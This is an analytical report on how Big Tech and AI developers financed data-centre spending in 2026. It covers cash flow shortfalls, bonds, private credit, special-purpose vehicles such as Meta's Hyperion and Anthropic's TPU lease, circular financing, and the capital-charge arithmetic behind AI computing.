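# Surplus capital, speculative bubbles and the pace of frontier AI development

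## What the question is and the terms it turns on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips and cooling and electrical equipment. Five large American cloud companies, Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, pay for a large part of the world's data centre capacity, some of it for their own products and some to rent to others. How they fund it matters to their lenders, and it matters to anyone who forecasts AI because growth in computing power has been one of the main sources of progress in the field.

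Capital expenditure is the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Operating cash flow is the cash that customers bring in, minus the costs of running the business day to day. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, and a company can pay it out to its owners, save it or use it to reduce its debts. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the large cloud companies had capital expenditure of $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than their record operating cash flow of $542.9 billion. Their capital expenditure had never exceeded their operating cash flow before in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, the same companies had free cash flow of $143.5 billion.

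In *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (July 2026), Murugaboopathy and Dogra compared analysts' forecasts for 2027 with results for 2025. They found that capital expenditure was expected to rise by about $1.57 for every extra dollar of operating cash flow, which would reduce free cash flow.

Outside investors can supply the difference as debt or equity. Debt is money that a company must repay with interest, whether or not the project succeeds. A bond is debt that investors can trade. Equity is ownership. Buyers of new shares have no right to repayment, but they get a share of all later profit, which leaves less for the existing shareholders. Alphabet used both in the third quarter of 2026. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company's capital expenditure was 121% of its operating cash flow.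 Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a kind of bond, raising some $32 billion more than the quarter's shortfall. It had a use for the extra money, because its plan for the year implied another $63 billion to $73 billion of capital expenditure by the end of December.

Profit and free cash flow can diverge this far because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years the company expects to use it, while the company pays for it at once. AI did not cause all of Alphabet's shortfall. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, also pointed to a $5.2 billion European Union fine and the cost of stocking AI chips that Google sells to others.

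### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for the spending is demonstrated returns, meaning that profit already earned from AI computing pays for the next round of data centres. Amazon's results only partly support this. Amazon (2026) reported an operating profit of $17.8 billion for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, in the third quarter, up from $11.4 billion a year before. But over twelve months the company's operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion, while its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion. Even if all the extra cash had come from AI, and much of it came from shops and ordinary cloud services, it would have covered only about two fifths of the extra spending.

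Expected returns could explain the rest. Most of a data centre's cost comes at the start and takes years to earn back, so a company has to build before it sees a profit. 王 makes this point in defence of negative free cash flow, and adds that the rating agency S&P expects the cash flow of six big spenders (the large cloud companies plus SpaceX) to recover only by 2029. Amazon's case for its spending rests on a forecast by its chief executive, Andy Jassy, that cloud revenue will grow by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

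Fear of losing to rivals belongs in the same category, though it is harder to see in the accounts. A search company may lose its existing advertising business if a competitor answers questions better. Part of its return on a data centre is therefore the loss it avoids, which will never appear as new profit. Every firm in an industry can sensibly reason this way, and together they can end up building more than customers will pay for.

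The surplus-capital explanation holds that AI has attracted so much money partly because it is one of the few things big enough to absorb investors' surplus capital. In economics, saving is income that people, companies and governments do not spend on current consumption. A company saves when it keeps profit instead of paying it out. Investment is spending on new productive assets, such as data centres, so buying an existing share does not count. Surplus capital is savings that exceed the available uses that are both safe and well rewarded, so owners who want a return settle for a lower one or take more risk.

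### How cheap capital lowers the bar

Surplus capital affects spending mainly through the required return, the lowest yearly return at which investors will fund a project. The required return sets the annual capital charge, which is the income an asset must earn each year, after running costs, to repay its price and give investors that return over its working life. For an asset that costs P, lasts n years and must return r a year, the charge is P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

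*Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), bases its estimates on a rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of a data centre's cost and the equipment inside it for the rest. If the equipment lasts five years and the building 25, a $100 million data centre must earn $22.5 million a year at a required return of 10%, and $19.8 million at 6%.

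This large fall in the required return reduces the annual earnings the data centre needs by only about an eighth, because the equipment has a short life. Its buyer has to recover the price within five years whatever the rate of return, and the return is a small part of the bill. For the building alone, the charge falls by 29%. If investors asked for no return, the data centre would still have to earn $16 million a year to repay its cost. Cheap capital can therefore make a marginal project viable, but not one that earns half of what it needs. Its influence may be larger than this arithmetic implies if investors who lack better options also become less careful about the forecasts they accept.

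The same data centre shows why the three explanations can all be true together. Suppose that comparable data centres already earn $15 million a year, and that the owner forecasts another $5.5 million from growing demand. The total of $20.5 million is enough to justify building at 6% but not at 10%, so the project wouldn't go ahead without surplus capital. It also wouldn't go ahead without the forecast or the $15 million already on record. Because the whole project depends on each of the three, it makes no sense to ask which is the real explanation or to give them percentages that add up to a hundred. It is more useful to ask how much spending would disappear if one of them went away and the others stayed.

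The interest rate on a loan is better evidence of surplus capital than the loan itself, since a lender with excellent alternatives would also lend to a data centre with reliable tenants. Aldasoro and colleagues looked at private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers outside banks and public bond markets. AI-related companies paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate and companies in other sectors paid 6.1. Lenders seem to have considered AI companies about as risky as other borrowers, while shareholders were paying prices that implied extraordinary profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either the lenders underestimate the risk or the shareholders overestimate future cash flows. Surplus capital would lead lenders to underprice risk, but misjudgement would have the same visible effect. Overestimated cash flows would point to inflated expectations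 and possibly a bubble.

Not every borrower gets easy terms, though. *AI“资本局* (董, 2026), an account of Morgan Stanley research, put the yields on Oracle's ten-year and thirty-year bonds at about 6.9% and 7.9%. A company that borrows at those rates has to care whether its data centres earn enough to justify their cost.

### From savings to capabilities

Even a large surplus of capital improves AI models only through several steps. Savings become finance for AI, that finance buys chips and data centres, some of the chips provide research compute, and research compute helps developers build more capable models. Each step can reduce or delay the effect.

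First, surplus savings may not become finance for AI. Savers have other uses for their money, and many lenders will not finance a half-built data centre. Aldasoro and colleagues name construction, power supply and dependence on a few tenants as risks that may put these projects beyond ordinary bank loans and bonds. Funds willing to take such risks have stepped in. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate, finds that pension funds and infrastructure investors increasingly hold claims on data centres that cloud companies use but do not own, according to a Columbia Business School summary of his work.

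Funding does not immediately become computing power. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that Microsoft cut its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Van Nieuwerburgh warns of shortages of power, grid connections and chips. When many buyers bid for the same scarce equipment, part of any extra money raises prices instead of buying more computing. Some of the planned spending is also not meant for AI. Amazon's $220 billion budget for 2026 includes robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

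Once the chips are running, researchers and customers compete for them. Training a model means feeding it large amounts of text and other data and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Serving a model, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. Research compute is the computing power a developer uses for experiments, automated research and training, rather than for serving customers. Many chips can be used for either training or serving. Jassy told investors that customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it, and the volume of text passing through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, grew nearly seventeenfold in a year. Such demand improves demonstrated returns, but in the short run it may slow research, because chips that are busy serving customers aren't available for experiments. A slump in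 demand could instead leave cheap, idle chips for any developer that still has money.

The last conversion, from research compute to capabilities (the tasks a model can do), is the least proportional. Experiments take ideas, people and time as well as chips, and a better training method can produce the same model with less computing, so doubling or halving research compute need not double or halve the pace of progress. More capable models also bring in more revenue and raise expectations, which draws in more finance and starts the sequence again.

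Safety work, the research and testing meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, is funded differently from capabilities work. Developers pay for some of it, and philanthropists and governments also contribute. A donor whose fortune is in technology shares has less to give after a crash, even if no data centres close, and a developer short of cash may cut its safety team before or after it cuts its chip orders. A downturn could therefore reduce safety work and capabilities work by different amounts and at different times.

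### Why a forecaster needs the answer

Anyone who extends the recent growth of computing power to 2028 or 2030 assumes that somebody will keep paying for it. A company that funds its spending from earned profit can continue even when lenders refuse. If it relies on surplus capital, the spending may stop when investors lose confidence, because they have to agree to it again every year. Spending based on expected returns falls somewhere in between, and is more secure when customers have signed contracts. Microsoft, for example, has $677 billion of contracted revenue that it has not yet booked.

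The companies differ greatly in how exposed they are. Oracle's capital expenditure in the year to May 2026 was $55.7 billion and its operating cash flow was $32 billion, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra. At least 43% of that spending therefore had to come from outside finance or reserves. Microsoft took in $58 billion from operations in the quarter to September and spent $39.4 billion, so it could have kept spending without borrowing. It still sold $25 billion of bonds in October, and its margin is shrinking.

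The five companies may be more exposed than their combined shortfall suggests. It was $14 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 2.5% of their capital expenditure. Including the $50.6 billion they paid out in dividends and share buybacks, they had to find about 12% of capital expenditure from borrowing, share sales or reserves. But much of their operating cash flow comes from advertising, shopping and office software, so it shows that they can afford to build data centres but gives little evidence of whether data centres are profitable. Some construction is also outside the companies' accounts. Columbia Business School describes a project linked to Meta with roughly $27 billion of debt in special purpose vehicles, which are companies set up for one deal that own the asset and owe the debt.

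Shareholders also supply capital, and they have been patient. They received 9.3% of operating cash flow in those nine months, down from 27.4% a year earlier. Mark Schilsky of JPMorgan told Ehsan's readers that investors accept this because they care "so much more about EPS [earnings per share] than FCF [free cash flow]". Earnings will come under more pressure as companies book the cost of the new chips.

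A fall in share prices alone is not enough to change an AI forecast. Alphabet's shares lost more than 12% on 29 October 2026, the day after the company reported that its cloud revenue had doubled. If Alphabet still builds what it planned, its shareholders are poorer but the supply of computing power is unchanged. A correction, meaning a sustained fall in AI investment, would affect AI research, but only after a delay, because builders tend to finish data centres that are nearly complete and chips already installed keep running for years.

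## Tracing where the money for AI computing comes from

A sources-and-uses account lists what a group of companies spent over some period and where the cash came from. The two sides have to match, since a company can spend only what it has earned, borrowed, raised from shareholders or saved earlier. For AI computing, an analyst starts with capital expenditure, removes the part unrelated to AI, subtracts the cash that operations produced, and then identifies who supplied the rest. Data centres that other companies own need separate treatment, because much of their cost does not appear in the accounts of the company that uses them.

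### What the spending buys

Company filings are the best place to start. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles them for the large cloud companies and reports capital expenditure of $155 billion in 2022, $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 came to about $755 billion.

The October 2026 earnings reports raise that total slightly. Amazon still plans to spend about $220 billion and Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion. Meta raised the bottom of its range to $135 billion and kept the top at $145 billion, while Microsoft lowered its forecast to $170 billion. By Fitzgerald's count, the four will spend $720 billion to $740 billion, up from $690 billion in the earlier forecasts. Adding the $55.7 billion that Oracle spent in its financial year to May 2026 gives about $785 billion for all five.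 That probably understates spending for the calendar year, because Oracle's spending is rising fast. It was $28.5 billion in the three months to August, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026).

The companies measure capital expenditure differently. Microsoft includes equipment and buildings acquired on finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Its figure for the September quarter was therefore $45.2 billion, although it paid only $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. Meta includes the principal it repays on such leases. Wachter and Wachter judge these differences small compared with the growth since 2023, which is fair for the trend, but they matter when comparing companies' ratios.

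Some of the spending would have happened without AI. The total was around $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, most of it for ordinary cloud computing, warehouses and offices. Subtracting that baseline leaves roughly $230 billion for AI in 2025 and $635 billion in 2026. These estimates are crude, because ordinary cloud computing has presumably grown since 2023, which would make the AI share smaller, and some of the 2022 spending was already for AI, which would make it larger.

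Amazon's spending figure needs the largest adjustment. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. About a third went elsewhere, including to robots and satellites, and even the cloud share includes servers for ordinary websites and databases.

Capital expenditure also leaves out some AI spending. Alphabet designs AI chips called tensor processing units (TPUs), and the systems it intends to sell count as inventory rather than long-lived assets. Rijo found that Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026, an increase that the company's managers linked to TPU sales. This spending on AI hardware lowers operating cash flow instead of raising capital expenditure.

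*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) priced a typical campus for training AI models, able to draw 200 megawatts of power, at $8.2 billion. The buildings cost about $2.2 billion, power connections $0.4 billion, and chips and other computing equipment $5.6 billion. About two thirds of the money buys equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete within a few years. Alphabet's split for the third quarter was nearly the same, with 65% going to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres. This split affects financing because lenders like long-lived buildings with reliable tenants, and companies have mostly had to buy the chips with their own money.

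### How much the companies can pay for themselves

For years the large cloud companies used less debt, relative to their assets, than other American companies. Their businesses produced enough cash to pay for everything they wanted to build. Aldasoro and colleagues argued in January 2026 that AI investment had become too large to fund this way and that the companies would have to move from cash to debt. The latest results support that argument for four of the five companies.

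| Company | Period | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Capital expenditure ($bn) | Share of operating cash absorbed | Free cash flow ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 months to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | 125% | −42.4 |
| Alphabet | Quarter to September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | 121% | −9.1 |
| Meta | Quarter to September 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | 106% | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Quarter to September 2026 | 58.0 | 39.4 | 68% | +18.6 |
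| Oracle | Quarter to August 2026 | 23.1 | 28.5 | 123% | −5.4 |

Amazon reports its cash flow over twelve-month periods, and its capital expenditure in the table is net of sales and incentives. Most of the outflow is recent, and 王 puts the third quarter alone at about $33.5 billion. The Meta figures match those in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) gives Oracle's capital expenditure and free cash flow, and the operating cash flow in the table is their sum.

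A single quarter's ratio can be misleading. Alphabet's operating cash flow fell by 13% from a year earlier, largely because of changes in working capital (money tied up in inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items), even though its operating profit rose by 30%. Over the first nine months of 2026, its capital expenditure was about 104% of its operating cash flow, well below the quarterly figure of 121%. Microsoft's ratio rises from 68% to 78% if finance leases count as spending.

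Oracle's operating cash flow of $23.1 billion exceeded its entire revenue for the quarter, $19.3 billion, most likely because customers paid in advance. *甲骨文电话会* (龙玥, 2026), an account of Oracle's call with analysts, reports that Oracle signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts in the quarter that need no further capital from the company, because customers pay in advance or bring their own hardware. Oracle expects capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion in the year to May 2027 but a net cash cost of at most $70 billion, so others would cover $20 billion or more. As a source of funds, a prepayment is closer to a loan from the customer than to profit, since Oracle still owes the computing.

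Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening divide between Microsoft and rivals that have turned to capital markets. The four biggest spenders still had positive free cash flow of $62.4 billion over twelve months, but Fitzgerald calculates that this was 70% less than a year before. Most of the money for AI computing still comes from customers who buy advertising, software, cloud services and goods. So far the companies have also funded most of the growth in spending themselves, using rising operating cash and cash they previously had left over. That surplus is running out, so if spending keeps growing faster than operating cash, outside investors will have to supply more of the money.

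### Borrowed money and new shares

After paying their shareholders, the five companies needed about $65 billion from borrowing, share sales or reserves in the first nine months of 2026. They raised far more. *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (徐燕燕, 2026) reports an estimate by the rating agency S&P that the five and SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI, raised over $400 billion in debt and equity by the end of August, almost all of it for AI infrastructure.

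The two figures are hard to reconcile if the money went straight into data centres. SpaceX can account for part of the difference. The rest must have gone to repaying old debts, buying stakes in other companies or building reserves for later construction. Money a company raises mixes with its other funds, and a company that borrows before a large building programme will report the new debt well before the spending. Gross fundraising is therefore a poor measure of how much AI construction depends on outside investors this year, though it may be a good sign of what the companies expect to need next year.

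Corporate bonds are the largest visible source. S&P estimates that the leading cloud companies sold nearly $300 billion of bonds in the first three quarters and expects over $400 billion for the year. No full breakdown by company is public, but some borrowing is known besides Alphabet's notes and Microsoft's October bonds. Amazon began a sale of up to $25 billion in July and sold its first sterling bonds in September. It also plans to borrow up to $80 billion against the hardware it buys. Oracle, which has less cash and a weaker credit rating, owes $125 billion in total.

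Companies have raised much less by selling new shares. Aldasoro and colleagues thought equity suited these projects poorly because AI share prices are volatile and new shares dilute existing owners. Alphabet still sold stock in the third quarter. Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support investment. This would let it raise equity without weakening its current voting shareholders' control.

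Private credit funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies have grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion. The funds negotiate terms directly with each borrower and usually hold the loan until it matures. Aldasoro and colleagues expect the total to reach between $300 billion and $600 billion by 2030. Their category includes "big data" and cloud technology firms as well as AI companies, so the total does not measure data-centre lending alone.

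Morgan Stanley's forecast, which Van Nieuwerburgh uses, gives private credit a larger part. Its analysts expected data centres for the large cloud companies to need about $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with more than half coming from outside the companies. *The Fed doesn’t know who’s financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, 2026) puts the outside share at $1.5 trillion. Debt would supply about $1.15 trillion of that, with $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from structured finance, in which a lender packages many claims and sells slices of them to investors. Outside shareholders would supply the remaining $350 billion or so.

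The forecast for bonds already looks far too low. The cloud companies sold more bonds in nine months of 2026 than Morgan Stanley expected for four years, although some of the proceeds may have refinanced old debt or paid for other things. One likely reason is that bonds are cheaper than special arrangements for companies with top credit ratings, so these companies use such arrangements only when they want something an ordinary bond cannot provide.

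Special purpose vehicles and supplier support complicate the split because the categories overlap. A special purpose vehicle is a kind of borrower, private credit is a kind of lender, and one loan can involve both. The safest method is to sort each dollar by who owes it and record the lender separately. A backstop, which is a promise to cover part of lenders' losses if a borrower or tenant stops paying, belongs in neither column. It supplies no cash unless that happens, although it may be why the lender agreed to lend.

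### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Hyperion, a campus under construction in Louisiana, will draw about 2 gigawatts. Meta at first owned the whole project, then sold 80% to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital for about $2.5 billion. The joint venture, Beignet, raised about $27 billion of debt in October 2025 for a project worth around $30 billion, so lenders provided roughly 90% of the money. S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

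The lenders wanted steady payments until the debt matures in 2049, while Meta wanted to be able to leave, since nobody knows what sort of data centre it will need in twenty years. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the contract gives each side most of what it wanted. Meta, the only tenant, has committed to five successive four-year leases starting in 2029, but at each renewal it may give up all or part of the campus. The venture then puts whatever Meta gives up on sale, and if the price is below a value fixed in the contract, Meta must pay the difference.

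If Meta left at a renewal when the guaranteed value was $20 billion, and the campus sold for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. A collapse in demand for AI computing would give Meta the most reason to leave, but every possible buyer would also want fewer data centres, so the campus would sell for less and Meta would owe a large payment under the guarantee. The lenders therefore have something close to a twenty-year promise from Meta.

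Under American accounting rules, Meta records neither the later leases nor the guarantee as a liability, although it must either renew the lease or risk having to pay out on the guarantee. Meta pays for this treatment through its rent, which covers Beignet's higher interest costs. Beignet pays 6.58% interest on its debt, at least one percentage point more than Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta would have paid on its own bonds. He estimates that the extra interest will exceed $5 billion over the life of the debt.

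He argues that Meta accepts the extra cost because shareholders value the company like a software business and might value it less if it held a lot of debt and buildings. This is an inference about motive, but the price difference is hard to explain otherwise. It also means that the 6.58% rate doesn't show what Meta must pay for capital, because Meta paid extra for the form of the loan.

The $30 billion probably does not cover the chips. By Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmarks, buildings and power for 2 gigawatts would cost about $26 billion, and computing equipment another $56 billion. If Meta fills Hyperion with its own chips, their cost will appear in its capital expenditure over the next few years, but the cost of the building will not.

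Meta has since used a similar structure for a campus in El Paso, Texas. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) reports that Meta owns 20% of the campus, funds run by BlackRock own the rest, and a vehicle called Sopaipilla raised roughly $12.5 billion in bonds. The projects have different owners and lenders, but both depend on Meta as their tenant. When S&P lowered its outlook on Meta in October 2026, it also lowered its outlook on both vehicles.

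### Google chips for Anthropic

Meta could have borrowed on its own. Anthropic, which develops Claude, was in a weaker position. When it announced a plan in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, of which $34.5 billion is for chips.

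In the chip deal, Anthropic agreed to rent more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years from a special purpose vehicle named AI XPV Platform. The vehicle buys the systems with money borrowed from investors, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, and Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. Lenders release the cash in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so the amount they have at risk roughly follows the value of the hardware they could seize. They should have released about $24 billion by summer 2027. The headline sum is therefore a commitment, and only part of it counts as 2026 spending.

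The debt comes in three classes. The $6 billion Class A1 pays one percentage point more than US government bonds. The $24 billion Class A2 pays 5.75%. The $4.5 billion Class B pays 8.5%, but its holders are paid only after those of A1 and A2. Broadcom, a chip company that gains business when customers install more TPUs, backs A1 and A2 but not B.

If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. The proceeds would go to the A1 and A2 investors, and Broadcom would cover what they were still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. For example, if the A1 and A2 investors were owed $25 billion at the time of default and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $10 billion and the B investors would get nothing.

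The B investors charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors, which on $24 billion comes to $660 million a year before any of it is repaid. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's promise to the A2 investors, because those investors also benefit from being paid first.

Anthropic would need to pay about $8.2 billion a year to repay $34.5 billion in five equal yearly instalments at about 6% interest. That is nearly all of its yearly revenue rate when it announced the plan, but less than a fifth of the rate it had reached by May 2026, which was over $47 billion. Lenders were financing expected returns, and in this case revenue grew quickly.

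Anthropic also needs data centres to house the chips. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud start-up, will rent them and supply the space to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf promised to fund any work needed to finish the buildings. If Fluidstack defaults there, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment towards the debt. Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for this support. The project's $3.2 billion of debt still pays 7.75% interest, which suggests that lenders face real risks despite Google's support, such as late construction.

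Epoch AI concludes from these deals that finance is unlikely to be the next limit on computing power for leading AI developers. The deals are good evidence that money was available in the first half of 2026, but weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic, since investors lent only $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion, or 13%, without Broadcom's protection. This financing structure can grow only while lenders trust the suppliers that back it. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone say they want it to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would make those suppliers' promises many times larger.

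### Whose savings these are

All of this money ultimately comes from people who gave up spending it. When large cloud companies fund data centres from operating cash, those people are mainly their shareholders, because the profit goes into data centres instead of dividends. Many households own these shares, directly or through pension and index funds, and few of them have made any decision about AI.

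For debt, public records usually identify the fund manager but not the savers who hold its funds. Funds run by Pimco, a bond manager, put about $18 billion into Hyperion, two thirds of the total, and another $10 billion into an Oracle data centre. Schmedders reports that they had sold about half of both holdings by late October 2026. The sale took no cash out of Hyperion, because another investor bought the bonds, but heavy selling raises the return the next borrower has to offer.

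Some of the savings that fund AI computing can be traced to named funds. CDPQ, which manages pension money in Canada, joined a $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. A Fidelity mutual fund open to ordinary investors held CoreWeave bonds with a face value of about $40 million, just over 1.6% of its portfolio. Insurers lend both directly and through private credit funds, and Epoch AI lists insurers and banks among the institutions that want predictable payments of this kind. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, are harder to find. None are among the named lenders in the Hyperion and Anthropic deals, though one could easily hold a share through an Apollo or Blackstone fund.

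Exposure to AI is uneven across private credit funds. Aldasoro and colleagues found that about a fifth of the funds lend to AI-related companies, and that these loans make up about 5% of the average fund's lending. If that average includes the funds with no AI loans, the funds that do lend to AI companies have about a quarter of their loans in AI on average. Most of these funds lock money in for four to eight years, so their investors generally cannot withdraw at short notice. This protects borrowers from a sudden run on the funds, but it doesn't guarantee them a new loan when the old one matures.

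No regulator has complete data on who finances AI computing. Gomes, a finance professor at the Wharton School, argues that the US Federal Reserve needs much better data on who would end up holding the debt and bearing the losses. Without it, any estimate of the share that pensioners, policyholders or foreign governments finance is guesswork.

### Counting each dollar once

One purchase can appear in several companies' accounts. Lenders give AI XPV Platform a dollar, the vehicle spends it on Google chips, the seller books it as revenue, and Anthropic later pays it back as rent. Adding up the loans, the chip sales and Anthropic's computing costs counts the same dollar three times. An analyst can avoid this by counting a use of money only where somebody buys the physical asset, and a source only where money enters the group of companies from outside.

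CoreWeave and similar firms own data centres and sell computing services to the large cloud companies, for which the fees are running costs rather than capital expenditure. Wachter and Wachter found that four such firms and xAI, an AI developer with its own data centres, spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025, none of it included in the totals for the five large companies. Microsoft supplied about two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. An account should include the chips CoreWeave bought but not the fees Microsoft paid to use them. Finance leases can cause double counting, because a building may appear both in Microsoft's capital expenditure and in the construction spending of the developer that owns it.

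Circular financing occurs when a supplier funds its own customer. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it all on that maker's chips, the maker reports $10 billion of sales, but no outside buyer has paid anything. The chips may prove useful, but the demand for them is evidence only of the supplier's own optimism. To measure outside demand, analysts have to subtract the supplier's investment from these sales.

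AI developers often buy computing from companies that invest in them. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and is its largest cloud provider. Alphabet owns a stake in Anthropic and supplies it with chips. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Even if all of Amazon's investment came back as cloud revenue, Anthropic would have to get most of the $100 billion from its customers, lenders and other shareholders, so circular investment can explain only part of that spending.

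Changes in the value of these stakes can also affect reported profit without bringing in cash. Amazon's profit for the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its investment in Anthropic. These gains did not come from customers, and Amazon could use them to pay for data centres only by selling some of its stake or borrowing against it.

Guarantees create a different kind of circular financing. The chip maker Nvidia has promised that until 2032 it will buy computing capacity that its customer CoreWeave cannot sell. Nvidia pays nothing under this promise while demand is strong. In a slump, it would have to pay for CoreWeave's idle chips just as its own sales were falling. Lenders who rely on the promise therefore depend on a guarantor exposed to the same slump.

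### Promises to pay later

Leases and purchase contracts are easy to miss because they may not enter the balance sheet until a building opens or a supplier delivers. The rating agency Moody's, cited by Van Nieuwerburgh, counted about $970 billion of lease commitments at the large cloud companies, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

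Alphabet's commitments are larger still when purchases are included. At the end of September, it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, notes that these commitments, which total $1.08 trillion, extend past 2031. The total includes energy and inventory, so some of the money will buy electricity or chips for resale.

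These commitments are promises of future spending, and each becomes capital expenditure, inventory or rent in the year Alphabet pays. Adding them all to this year's capital expenditure would therefore count future data centres twice. But leaving them out makes the companies look freer to stop spending than they are, because a company that cancels every new project next year will still owe for the chips, power and buildings it has already ordered.

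## Testing whether revenue and expected returns justify the spending

AI computing has demonstrated returns if its current income, after running costs, covers the annual capital charge on the chips and buildings in use. The comparison excludes data centres under construction because they cannot yet earn income. A shortfall would mean that the case for the investment depends on future income, though the owners may still have been right to build.

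### What $100 billion of data centres must earn

Suppose a company spends $60 billion on chips that last five years and $40 billion on buildings that last twenty. At a required return of 10%, the annual capital charge is $15.8 billion for the chips and $4.7 billion for the buildings, or $20.5 billion in all. The company must have that much left after paying for electricity, staff and repairs. If those costs take half of its revenue (a cash margin of 50%), it needs about $41 billion of revenue a year.

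| Working life of chips | Annual capital charge ($bn) | Revenue needed at 40% margin ($bn) | Revenue needed at 50% margin ($bn) | Revenue needed at 60% margin ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 28.8 | 72.1 | 57.7 | 48.0 |
| 4 years | 23.6 | 59.1 | 47.3 | 39.4 |
| 5 years | 20.5 | 51.3 | 41.1 | 34.2 |
| 6 years | 18.5 | 46.2 | 36.9 | 30.8 |

Raising the required return from 10% to 15% increases the five-year charge to $24.3 billion, a slightly larger effect than shortening the chips' life by a year.

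Chip life is the most disputed number here. A chip may run for many years, but its owner will replace it early if a newer one does much more work with the same electricity, especially where power is scarce. But customers will rent old chips for simpler jobs as long as computing is scarce. Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that long estimates overstate profits because chip makers replace their products every two to three years. Wachter and Wachter assume four years, and the Bank for International Settlements bulletin uses five.

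The choice of depreciation period changes reported profit a great deal. A company that buys $60 billion of chips records an expense of $10 billion a year if it spreads the cost evenly over six years, or $20 billion a year over three.

Loan contracts show how much of this risk lenders will take. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's payments on its Google chips repay the debt within a five-year lease, so those lenders don't depend on what the chips earn afterward. CoreWeave's lenders have accepted more risk. Schmedders notes that one of the company's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. Repayment in those last two years depends on continued demand for the equipment.

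### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic’s revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) identifies that as the company’s first operating profit.

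Anthropic's return to a loss looks worse than it is. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company, in its amended prospectus, blamed mainly $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without stock-based pay and the charitable charges, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%. Its short-term computing costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, which hurts its margin but is evidence that owners of available chips can charge high prices today.

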